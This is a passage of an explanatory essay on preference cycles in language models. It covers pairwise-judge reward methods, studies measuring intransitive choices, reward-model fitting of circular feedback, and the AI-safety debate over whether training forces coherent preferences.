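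*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds graded verdicts. A judge rates one answer against another from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and the system takes a weighted average. Because the scale ends at 2, any larger difference counts as 2. Suppose the gaps between the flats were twice as wide, so that A led B by 2 on rent and by 2 on the journey but trailed by 4 on quiet. The judge could give only −2 for quiet, and A would win by 2 points in total. B would beat C and C would beat A by the same margin. The judge also writes new criteria for each pair, based on how the two answers differ, which is the feature that made the shards cycle.

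During training, the system compares each answer only with one reference answer, drawn at random from the group. This gives every answer a number, so the rewards cannot cycle, but the draw can determine which answer gets the highest reward. With the stretched flats, A gets the highest reward if B is the reference, B if C is, and C if A is. The random draw affects the result in the same way as the broker's schedule of viewings.

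*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting wins. For each criterion, a judge compares every pair among eight answers, and each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge is consistent on each criterion, these scores are Borda points rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system then weights the criteria, favouring those that separate the answers and do not duplicate one another, and rewards each answer for being near the best observed results and far from the worst. Models trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, against 57.9 when the judge scored each answer alone and the rest of the method stayed the same.

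The method shares the Borda count's weakness. With equal starting weights, the three flats each receive a reward of 0.50. Adding flat D, the poor copy of B, raises B's reward to 0.62, while A gets 0.51, C 0.49 and D 0.38. During training the model itself produces the group of answers, so a weak near-copy of one answer can raise that answer's reward.

Two other systems compare pairs without counting wins. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) includes a judge that scores both members of a pair under three criteria, four times each, and averages the scores before a Bradley–Terry model turns them into preferences. An answer's score can change with its rival, so averaging does not guarantee transitive preferences. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training models on medical questions, adds up scores and uses a pairwise judge only when all eight answers in a group have exactly equal rewards, a tie like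 the one among the three flats. It splits the eight into four separate pairs and accepts a verdict only if the judge gives the same one with the answers in the opposite order. Each answer meets only one rival, so these verdicts cannot form a cycle, even if the judge would produce one when comparing every pair.

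## Measured preference cycles in language models

Since 2025, researchers have run several tests for preference cycles in language models. Results range from almost no cycles to inconsistency in nearly every case, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted as inconsistent.

Models' answers vary as people's do, so researchers estimate how often a model chooses one option over another, and then apply one of three standards, each familiar from the studies of people:

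- The option that the model chooses more than half the time counts as the preferred one, and these majority verdicts must form an ordering.
- The choices must fit one fixed score per option, with independent noise of the same kind added to every score. If the model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must then choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices.
- The choices must fit some mixture of rankings, from which the model draws one each time. This requires the triangle condition.

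The standards can give different results for the same choices:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority verdicts form an ordering | Fits one ranking with independent noise | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No |

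Only the last two rows contain a cycle in the ordinary sense, and only the last is the kind that a reliable vote would produce. The mixture standard is so demanding that the third row fails it even though the model follows the ranking A, B, C at least nine times in ten on every pair. The probabilities around the loop are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, which add up to 2.08, just over the limit of 2.

### Cycles among 500 outcomes

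Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the first standard to 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They collected 20 answers for each pair, listing each outcome first in half of them. They then drew random sets of three outcomes and measured how often the preferences formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the rate fell below 1 per cent for the largest models.

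Mazeika and colleagues chart some of the rates as base-10 logarithms. The value for OpenAI's GPT-4o is −1.61, which means that about 2.5 per cent of the sets were cyclic. The value for a simulated model that answers at random is −0.484, or about 33 per cent. This is surprisingly high, because random verdicts on three pairs form a cycle only a quarter of the time if no pair ties. Twenty coin tosses split ten to ten about 18 per cent of the time, so the calculation may have counted some ties as links in a cycle.

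Even a low rate means many cycles on a long list. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a 1 per cent rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. Still, a single ranking described the choices well overall. The researchers fitted a utility model that gave each outcome an average score and its own amount of noise. For GPT-4o, the model predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting, against 50.3 per cent for the random answers.

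This is good evidence that the larger models had roughly consistent preferences over a varied list, but weak evidence against majority voting among criteria, which seldom produces cycles unless someone has chosen the options to produce them. The benchmark cycle rate for three unrelated criteria is only 5.6 per cent, and correlated criteria could bring that below 1 per cent. Most sets also contain outcomes that are far apart, such as the kayak and the asteroid, which almost any rule would rank consistently. The 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not describe current ones.

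### Testing for one ranking with noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied the second standard, and nearly every model failed it. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, with four prompt wordings, both orders of the options, and random letters as option labels.

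Their test compares the observed choices with simulated ones:

1. They calculate each item's average win rate against the other 49, which is its Borda count in another form.
2. They fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability that one beats the other. The curve may take any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
3. They simulate 1,000 sets of choices from that curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data.
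4. They measure how far the real and the simulated choices fall short of the condition in the second standard, on average over sets of three items.

If the real shortfall is larger than almost all the simulated ones, a single ranking with independent noise is a poor explanation. The test rejected that explanation for nearly every combination of model and task.

Some of this could have come from pooling answers to different wordings, or to the same pair in different orders. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall was larger than in the simulations every time, and all the results were significant at the 5 per cent level. The typical excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 on city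 populations, which is too small to matter in practice.

One example is a true cycle. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But as the second row of the table above shows, a model can fail the test without a cycle, so counting failures doesn't measure how common cycles are.

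They also do not contradict the finding that a utility model fits GPT-4o's choices. The test rules out noise that is the same for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose three options have average scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, and noise with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first beats the second 51 per cent of the time, the second beats the third almost always, and the first beats the third only 63 per cent of the time. These choices fail the second standard badly, even though each option has one fixed average score and the majority choices rank the options consistently.

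### How many rankings a model seems to have

Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture model in which a language model's choices come from up to five rankings, each consistent in itself. The language model first draws one of these rankings, each of which has its own probability. It then either tosses a fair coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ranking's scores.

The number of rankings matters less than how the weight is spread over them, so the researchers report an *effective number* of rankings. If the rankings have weights π₁, π₂ and so on, this number is

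exp(−π₁ log π₁ − π₂ log π₂ − …).

It equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight, and 2 if two rankings have half each. Weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent give about 2.6. The fitted values were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
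| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark four fits in which the estimation procedure did not converge properly. The highest values, 4.89 and 4.86, may also be less reliable because they are close to the maximum of five. In the researchers' simulations from a known mixture, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

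To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to models having nearly a single ranking on those two tasks, but their own estimates fit that explanation poorly, since most of the models had several rankings on both.

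The eight values of 1.00 are a harder problem for the theory. In each case the mixture model converged to a single ranking, yet the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with independent noise. Something other than a few competing rankings must therefore explain at least part of the inconsistency. It could be noise that affects related options together, which Chawla and colleagues say they cannot separate from multiple rankings, or a rule that compares the two options directly, such as a threshold or a vote.

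### What the rankings look like

The moral dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture model to the human answers and found three rankings. The first, with 59 per cent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal, and sacrifices children and pregnant women. The third has no clear interpretation.

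Google's Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking on this task, and it resembles the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B has two rankings, neither of which resembles either of the main human ones, and its overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's. Some pairs of models disagree overall but share one of their underlying rankings, while others agree overall even though some of their underlying rankings conflict.

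A language model whose choices fit several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values, because models also had several rankings of city populations, where there is one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in its main ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values that they see in the moral task. But the mixture model treats both cases alike, so its results cannot be used to distinguish a conflict of values from a persistent mistake. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the rankings independently, for instance against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

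### A parliament that draws lots

In the mathematics of Chawla and colleagues, a language model makes each choice by lottery. It draws one ranking, and the others have no influence on that answer. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless call the model a "parliament of thoughts" and write that its decisions resemble voting.

In this account, voting happens only when a researcher asks the same questions many times and counts the answers, as the student did with the academic's choices of meeting place. A user who asks once gets an answer that follows one consistent ranking.

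The researchers measured the mixture's predictive gains only against single rankings. A mixture has to satisfy the triangle condition, so it cannot reproduce a reliable cycle. It would therefore fit badly if a language model did choose by majority vote among its criteria. Researchers looking for voting would have to check for choices that no mixture can explain.

### Moral choices that fit no mixture

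Wasson and colleagues made that check using seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the basic concerns behind moral judgments. For each principle they used six one-sentence descriptions of someone violating it, sorted into six blocks from most to least severe. One block includes a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The model had to say which of two situations was morally worse.

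Seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Six blocks, two orders and five models gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The prompt labelled the situations 1 and 2, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each number as the first token of its reply. This gave the exact probability of each choice from a single question, without repeated sampling.

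They tested every set against the first and third standards, and against a stricter version of the first in which the model follows one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. The table shows how many of its 12 sets each model passed:

| Model | One ranking, over half the time | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
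| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

The first column implies that 24 sets, or 40 per cent, contained at least one cycle, which seems far more than Mazeika and colleagues found. Most of the difference comes from counting whole sets instead of trios of principles. Each set of 21 choices covers 35 trios, and a single cyclic trio makes the whole set count as cyclic. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cyclic trios among the 2,100, a rate of about 1.9 per cent, which is close to the 2.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Random verdicts would make about 525 of the trios cyclic and put all seven principles in a consistent order only 0.24 per cent of the time.

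Some of the cycles look stable. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each cycled over the same three situations in both presentation orders. In these situations, a staff member talks over a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general declares that he would never buy an American product. Noise is unlikely to explain a cycle that appears in both models and both orders. A vote among criteria could produce it, but so could a threshold or a standard of judgment that changes from pair to pair.

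### Presentation order

The order of the two situations had a large effect. The 60 sets form 30 pairs that differ only in which situation came first, and in 26 of them the ranking or the list of cycles changed. In Grok's fourth block, for example, physical care fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. Between the two rankings, 18 of the 21 verdicts reversed, so on those 18 pairs of situations Grok favoured the same position both times, whichever situation was in it.

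A bias toward one answer position casts doubt on some of the successes as well as the failures. Suppose a researcher always lists fairness before loyalty, loyalty before sanctity, and so on. A model that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and the reverse ranking when the researcher swaps the order. It passes every transitivity test in both orders while ignoring the situations.

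Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to pick one option. In their example, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when offered $3,000 or a car. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 choice into a 50–50 split, and they found that this made their utility models predict held-out choices much better.

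The example is persuasive for the car, where changing the sum moves the choice in a sensible direction, but it explains Grok's fourth block less well. If order decides 18 of 21 verdicts, indifference would mean that Grok had hardly any view on which violation was worse, including whether running over a squirrel on purpose was worse than sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team.

### How averaging hides cycles

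When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all six blocks and both orders, four of the five models passed both the majority standard and the mixture standard. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. Averaging can hide inconsistency, since Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture of rankings although none of its 12 separate sets did. The averages alone would suggest that models from different companies share a consistent, human-like moral hierarchy.

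Averaging can hide cycles in one model's choices, just as pooling can hide them in a group of people. If a model always follows a cycle in one set of choices and the reverse cycle in another, the average is 50 per cent on every pair, which an even mixture of any ranking and its opposite would also produce. Averaging sets that each fit a mixture of rankings always gives another that fits, because the combined choices are a larger mixture. But the majority choices can form a cycle after averaging even when they don't in any of the separate sets.

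Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets. This is overstated for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to the one they list for its fourth block, in both orders. Averaging seems to have smoothed out variation around a ranking that GPT-5.2 sometimes follows. The criticism is stronger for Gemini, whose separate sets included near-opposite rankings depending on the order.

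### Why the findings on mixtures differ

Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a language model's choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings fits only 22 per cent of sets, and concluded that there is little evidence that language models draw from several rankings. Both findings can be right, because several rankings can predict choices better than one without fitting them exactly. Chawla and colleagues compared the errors of two imperfect approximations, whereas Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly.

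That requirement is strict when applied to exact probabilities. Estimates from repeated answers have a margin of error, and researchers normally allow small violations within it. First-token probabilities have no sampling error, so a set fails even if it misses the requirement only slightly, as in the third row of the table at the start of this section. Llama 4 followed a single ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair in only one set, and even that set fit no mixture. Many of the 47 failures could therefore come from choices that are very consistent, but slightly less so on the pair that should be easiest. Measuring how far each set missed would separate these from reliable cycles.

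The two studies also collected different data. Wasson and colleagues needed the probabilities before the model had written anything, so they switched off reasoning. They note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. Chawla and colleagues counted final answers, and some of the models they tested reasoned before answering. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and questions, so the effect of reasoning on these results is unknown.

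Pooling may also explain part of the gap. Chawla and colleagues tested for noise within each wording and order, but they estimated the number of rankings from answers pooled over all eight combinations. If a model ranks the items one way under one wording and another way under a second, the pooled answers mix two rankings, even if the model never varies when the prompt stays the same. Some of the fitted rankings may therefore come from differences between the prompts. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording and order would show how many rankings remain when the prompt is fixed.

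### Choices between investments

Economists have found more consistency in a simpler setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between assets that differed in expected return and in risk, given as a standard deviation. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and the models avoided assets with both lower return and higher risk. All the models were risk-averse, to different degrees.

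The options in this test differed on only two criteria. Two criteria with equal votes cannot produce a strict cycle, so the result is not evidence for or against majority voting. It does count against the threshold rule that Tversky used with gambles, if some of the assets were close enough for a threshold to matter.

Moving an asset to another place on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and adding a clearly worse third asset could change the strength of preference between the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the choice itself changes only when the options are nearly equal in value.

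### What inconsistency could cost

Inconsistent judgments can distort a result even if nobody tries to exploit them. Chawla and colleagues cite work by Yi Xu and colleagues, who found that language models acting as judges have cyclic preferences between answers, so a ranking of AI systems depends on which system serves as the baseline. Whoever picks the baseline can therefore influence the ranking, even unknowingly, just as the broker can influence the outcome by controlling the agenda.

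Buchanan and Foster point out that if the choices of a model that handles money cycle, a trader could use it as a money pump, extracting wealth from the person it acts for. The cycle would not need to be reliable. Suppose a model draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability for each offer, and always values the flat it ranks higher by more than the fee for swapping. It accepts each swap in the cycle two times in three, so a trader who repeats refused offers needs 4.5 offers on average to collect three fees, compared with three offers for a model that votes. This model passes the mixture standard, and each of its choices is consistent with some ranking.

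A preference for the first option listed could also lose a model money. Suppose GPT-4o holds $3,000, and this preference extends to slightly smaller sums and to real trades. A trader offers a car for the $3,000, listing the car first, and the model accepts. He then offers $2,900 for the car, listing the money first, and the model accepts again. He can repeat this, paying $100 less each time, until the sum is so low, somewhere above $1,000, that the model keeps the car in either order. An average over the two orders would show only indifference between the car and the money. A person would probably notice after a round or two, but a model that receives each offer in a new conversation has no record of the earlier ones.

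## Whether training removes cycles

A model that loses $100 each time it trades around a preference cycle scores badly on any measure that counts the money, so a developer who trained it on such a measure might expect the cycle to disappear. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries actions, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. If the same outcome always earns the same reward, the rewards rank the outcomes transitively, and a model that pays to return to its starting point earns less than one that stays put.

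The flats show how the correction works. Let s(X) be the reward for ending up in flat X, and c the fee for a swap. On a lap from A to C to B and back to A, the three swaps change the reward by

s(C) − s(A) − c, s(B) − s(C) − c and s(A) − s(B) − c.

The scores cancel over the three swaps, so the changes in reward add up to −3c, and at least one swap loses c or more whatever the scores are. In the version where C scores 6.5 in total, A and B score 6, and the fee is 0.1, swapping A for C changes the reward by +0.4, C for B by −0.6, and B for A by −0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest against giving up C for B. Reversing that one preference is enough to remove the cycle, because the agent's verdicts then form the ordering C, A, B.

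John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) sets up a world that suits this kind of reasoning, where each action fully determines the next state and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Even there, a fee matters only if the final state includes the agent's money. A free lap around a cycle leaves the agent where it began.

### Cycles that cost nothing

The original flats all score 6, so without fees every choice between them earns the same reward. An agent that chooses in a cycle earns as much as one that tosses a coin or always takes A, and training on those choices gives it no reason to change.

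When the totals differ, the loss can still be small. With C at 6.5, an agent that votes among its criteria goes wrong only when it takes B over C, and it averages 6.17 over the three pairs, against 6.33 for an agent that always takes the better flat. The loss is far larger in the vote that moved the flat-hunter three hours from her office, so training should correct that vote much sooner. Training therefore acts on choices that lose a lot of value, whether or not they belong to a cycle. It would probably turn voting into something closer to adding scores, but leave cycles among options of nearly equal value.

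An agent can also learn to avoid the loss while its preferences stay cyclic. The flat-hunter who counted the fee as a fourth criterion refused every paid swap. Such an agent would score perfectly in training on paid swaps, but it would still cycle when swaps were free, and the broker who took his money through the rent could still exploit it.

Developers can't train a model on every option it will later meet, because they can't foresee them all. A model that learns only that C is better than B may cycle among the next three flats as it did among the first three, whereas learning how much a step of quiet is worth in rent carries over to new flats.

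Whether the swaps must occur in sequence for training to penalise the loss depends on how the reward is given. A reward function that scores the agent's final flat and subtracts the fee penalises the losing swap even when it occurs alone. If a person instead approves each swap whenever the new flat is better on more criteria, every swap in the cycle earns approval. Only someone who added up the fees at the end would notice the loss, and a developer who rewards single replies never does this.

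### The dispute over coherence

Some writers on AI safety make the broader claim that any sufficiently capable agent will end up with consistent preferences because inconsistent ones waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the case for this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, arguing that someone whose preferences among places run in a circle will waste a lot of time and money on taxi rides between them. The argument doesn't favour any particular place, since any consistent ordering would avoid this waste.

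Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the usual argument in three steps:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to choose *dominated* strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
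2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will therefore be representable as maximising expected utility.

Thornley denies the first step. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, among them completeness and transitivity. It isn't about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. So neither theorem explains why an agent with a cycle would stop having one. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but Thornley points out that they are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions that might be false.

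One such assumption is that the agent won't follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, this policy blocks the pumps that would otherwise exploit the gaps, and Thornley shows that it never requires the agent to act against a preference. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, however, and the flat-hunter's are not. If she moves from A to C, the policy forbids B, because she has turned down A and prefers A to B. She must therefore refuse B, although she prefers it to C. Once she has refused B, the policy also forbids staying in C, because she prefers B to C. She has to go back to A, which means turning down C, and because she prefers C to A, the policy then forbids all three flats.

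So the policy defends incomplete preferences but not cyclic ones. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, and concludes that they establish nothing about an agent with incomplete preferences. That conclusion seems too quick when the agent has a strict cycle. The flat-hunter ranks every pair of flats the broker offers her, so he could still money-pump her even if her preferences had a gap elsewhere.

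Defenders replied that Thornley had attacked a definition they didn't use. They use "coherence theorem" more loosely, to mean that if an agent avoids harming itself in some way, we can view it as having a matching kind of consistency. Thornley answered that the definition came from earlier authors. Much of this dispute concerns gaps, and here the defenders can point to the deal between John and David over pizza, which gives a committee of vetoes a reason to close them. Neither side defends strict cycles as a sensible way to choose. Thornley does find a relevant mistake in an early version of the argument, where Steve Omohundro treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. An agent with two criteria that rank three options CAB and BCA has no cycle, yet no utility function fits it, so training that removed every cycle might still not produce an ordering.

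Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends coherence arguments against Rohin Shah and others who doubted that they show advanced AI will pursue goals. As the title suggests, she argues for a force, which can be weak or meet resistance. This suits trained systems better than a theorem does, because we can then ask how strong the force is. For the flats, the force equals the fee plus or minus the difference in scores, and without a fee it can be zero.

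The philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris summarises: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. Together, these claims would make advanced AI easy to predict. The limits of training bear on the first claim, because an agent trained on paid swaps has learned to avoid only one kind of exploitation, and only on options like those it saw in training.

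Today's language models remain exploitable after extensive training. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites Chadwick and colleagues, who found that models' intransitive preferences and incoherent probabilities leave them open to money pumps and to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but substantially fewer when models spent more tokens on reasoning. This helps the defenders a little, since it suggests that some inconsistency comes from too little reasoning. It doesn't show that training removed any inconsistency, because a model may reason its way to a consistent answer and still have cyclic preferences when it answers immediately.

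### How a reward model fits circular feedback

So far, the reward has mostly been a fixed number for each outcome. For a language model, the reward often comes from people's judgments, which may contain cycles. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to those choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

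When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives each answer as many expected wins as it had in the data. The table shows four patterns of feedback on three answers, and how many wins each answer gets on average from one comparison with each of the other two:

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Average wins for A, B, C | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
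| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1, 1, 1 | Tie |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 1, 1, 1 | Tie |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1, 1, 1 | Tie |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | C above B above A |

In the first three rows, coin tosses, a mild cycle and a unanimous cycle all produce the same reward model. Only the fit differs. The model matches the coin-toss probabilities exactly but predicts the unanimous cycle no better than chance.

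What the language model then learns depends on a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(reward/τ).

After a tie, the feedback leaves the proportions of the three answers unchanged, so if the model favoured A before, it still does.

The result in the last row is worse because the cycle is lopsided. The fitted score of C is about 0.13 above that of B. With τ = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of C against B by about 800, although 60 per cent of the judges preferred B to C. The trained model writes C almost every time, so an observer would find no sign in its answers of the cycle or of the majority preference that the reward model's scores reversed.

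Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of answers ties, some reward model ranks the answers in the majority's order exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This holds however complicated the model's formula is. The result matches the earlier one because a reward model is a utility function for answers.

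Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. If at least three judges each rank n answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. The same holds if some answers are better than others, as long as the differences are bounded. For that case they use the *Luce model*, in which each answer has a weight and each judge builds a ranking by drawing a first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then a second from the rest in the same way, and so on.

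The theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Under the Luce model, a judge's choice between two answers follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weights as scores. In a large population of such judges, the majority always prefers the answer with the greater weight, and a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from small panels and, as in elections, become rarer when more people take part, unless the majority preferences of the whole population form a cycle. The theorem gives no estimate of how often they do.

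Liu and colleagues also assume that no single judge has cyclic preferences, arguing that nobody could align a model with even one such person. This assumption excludes May's 17 students. But the paper's result about reward models depends only on the percentage of answers favoring each option in a pair, so it also applies to one person who counts criteria and gives the same circular answers every day.

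### Training signals that keep the cycle

Some researchers have dropped the single score. Google DeepMind researchers introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, in which a neural network estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Because it compares answers in pairs, the network can represent a cycle. Two copies of the language model are then trained against each other, each to write answers that people prefer to the other's. The solution is an equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time.

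For a symmetric cycle, the equilibrium is a third of each answer, as in rock-paper-scissors. For the lopsided cycle in the last row of the table, it is 25 per cent A, 50 per cent B and 25 per cent C. Each answer's share is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two, so B gets the most because the margin between C and A is the widest. The reward model fitted to the same feedback led to C almost every time.

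Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. A cycle among some of the answers isn't enough, as one of their examples shows. Three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the votes, so the equilibrium is always to give the fourth. In another example, five judges have the same rankings, apart from the labels, as the five criteria that showed how the Borda count can overrule a majority. The equilibrium is always to give the majority's winner, whereas a fully optimised reward-trained model would always give the answer with the best average rank. With three judges and n answers, the chance that one answer beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*,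 use the same kind of equilibrium to choose among AI systems instead of answers, because it always exists and picks the outright winner whenever there is one.

Training a model to the equilibrium teaches it to choose at random among the answers in a cycle rather than removing the cycle. This determines which answers it writes, but not which of two answers it would choose if a user asked for the better one. A broker trying to exploit a cycle would look for it in those pairwise choices.

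Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build a preference model that contains both a ranking and a cycle. Their score for answer i against answer j is

r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The first part is the Bradley–Terry difference. In the second, vᵢ and vⱼ are lists of numbers that describe the two answers, and W is a matrix that makes the term change sign when the answers are swapped. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the term is the sine of the angle from i to j. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next by sin 120° = 0.87, a probability of 70 per cent. The three probabilities around the loop sum to 2.11, more than any mixture of rankings can produce.

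The circular term alone cannot represent an answer D that beats all three answers in a cycle A, B, C. All three would have to lie within the half-circle ahead of D, but a cycle has to go all the way round. Adding dimensions solves this for only some cycles. Adding r solves it for all of them, because the sine is at most 1, so D wins whenever its score is more than 1 above the others'. This split between r and the circular term is like the one Zwicker found in majority margins, with each answer's average score against all the others in place of its Borda count.

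To test the design, Huang and colleagues made cyclic data from existing answers rated separately for helpfulness, honesty and similar qualities. They chose three answers such that each beat another on a different quality, and labelled each pair by the quality on which the intended winner was ahead. They also added a fourth answer that beat the other three. The preference models learned in two stages. Their accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 per cent, the score of a model that recognises the best answer and guesses on the three pairs that don't include it. It then rose towards 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. The combined model finished the first stage faster than the purely circular model and ended with higher accuracy.

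Here training did the opposite of removing a cycle. The models began without one and acquired it, because the labels rewarded it.

The results on real feedback are less striking, and nobody knows whether that feedback contains cycles. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a preference model can pick good answers from several candidates, the combined model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 70.95 per cent, against 70.10 for Bradley–Terry. On a smaller base model, the averages were 57.63 and 55.93. These gains could come from the combined model's extra flexibility. In one configuration, removing a component of the combined model raised its average by 0.58 points, so the differences between designs are not much larger than the effects of such details.

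Huang and colleagues used the combined model to train a language model over three rounds. Their best schedule raised the weight of the circular part from 0 in the first round to 0.42 in the last, and lowered the weight of the ranking part from 2 to 1.58. The resulting model won 41.9 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers. The figure was 40.6 per cent when both parts had a constant weight of 1, and 38.7 per cent when the circular part was emphasised first. They take this as a reason to teach quality before nuance, but one would equally expect these results if much of the circular part were noise. They did not measure whether the trained language models had cyclic preferences.

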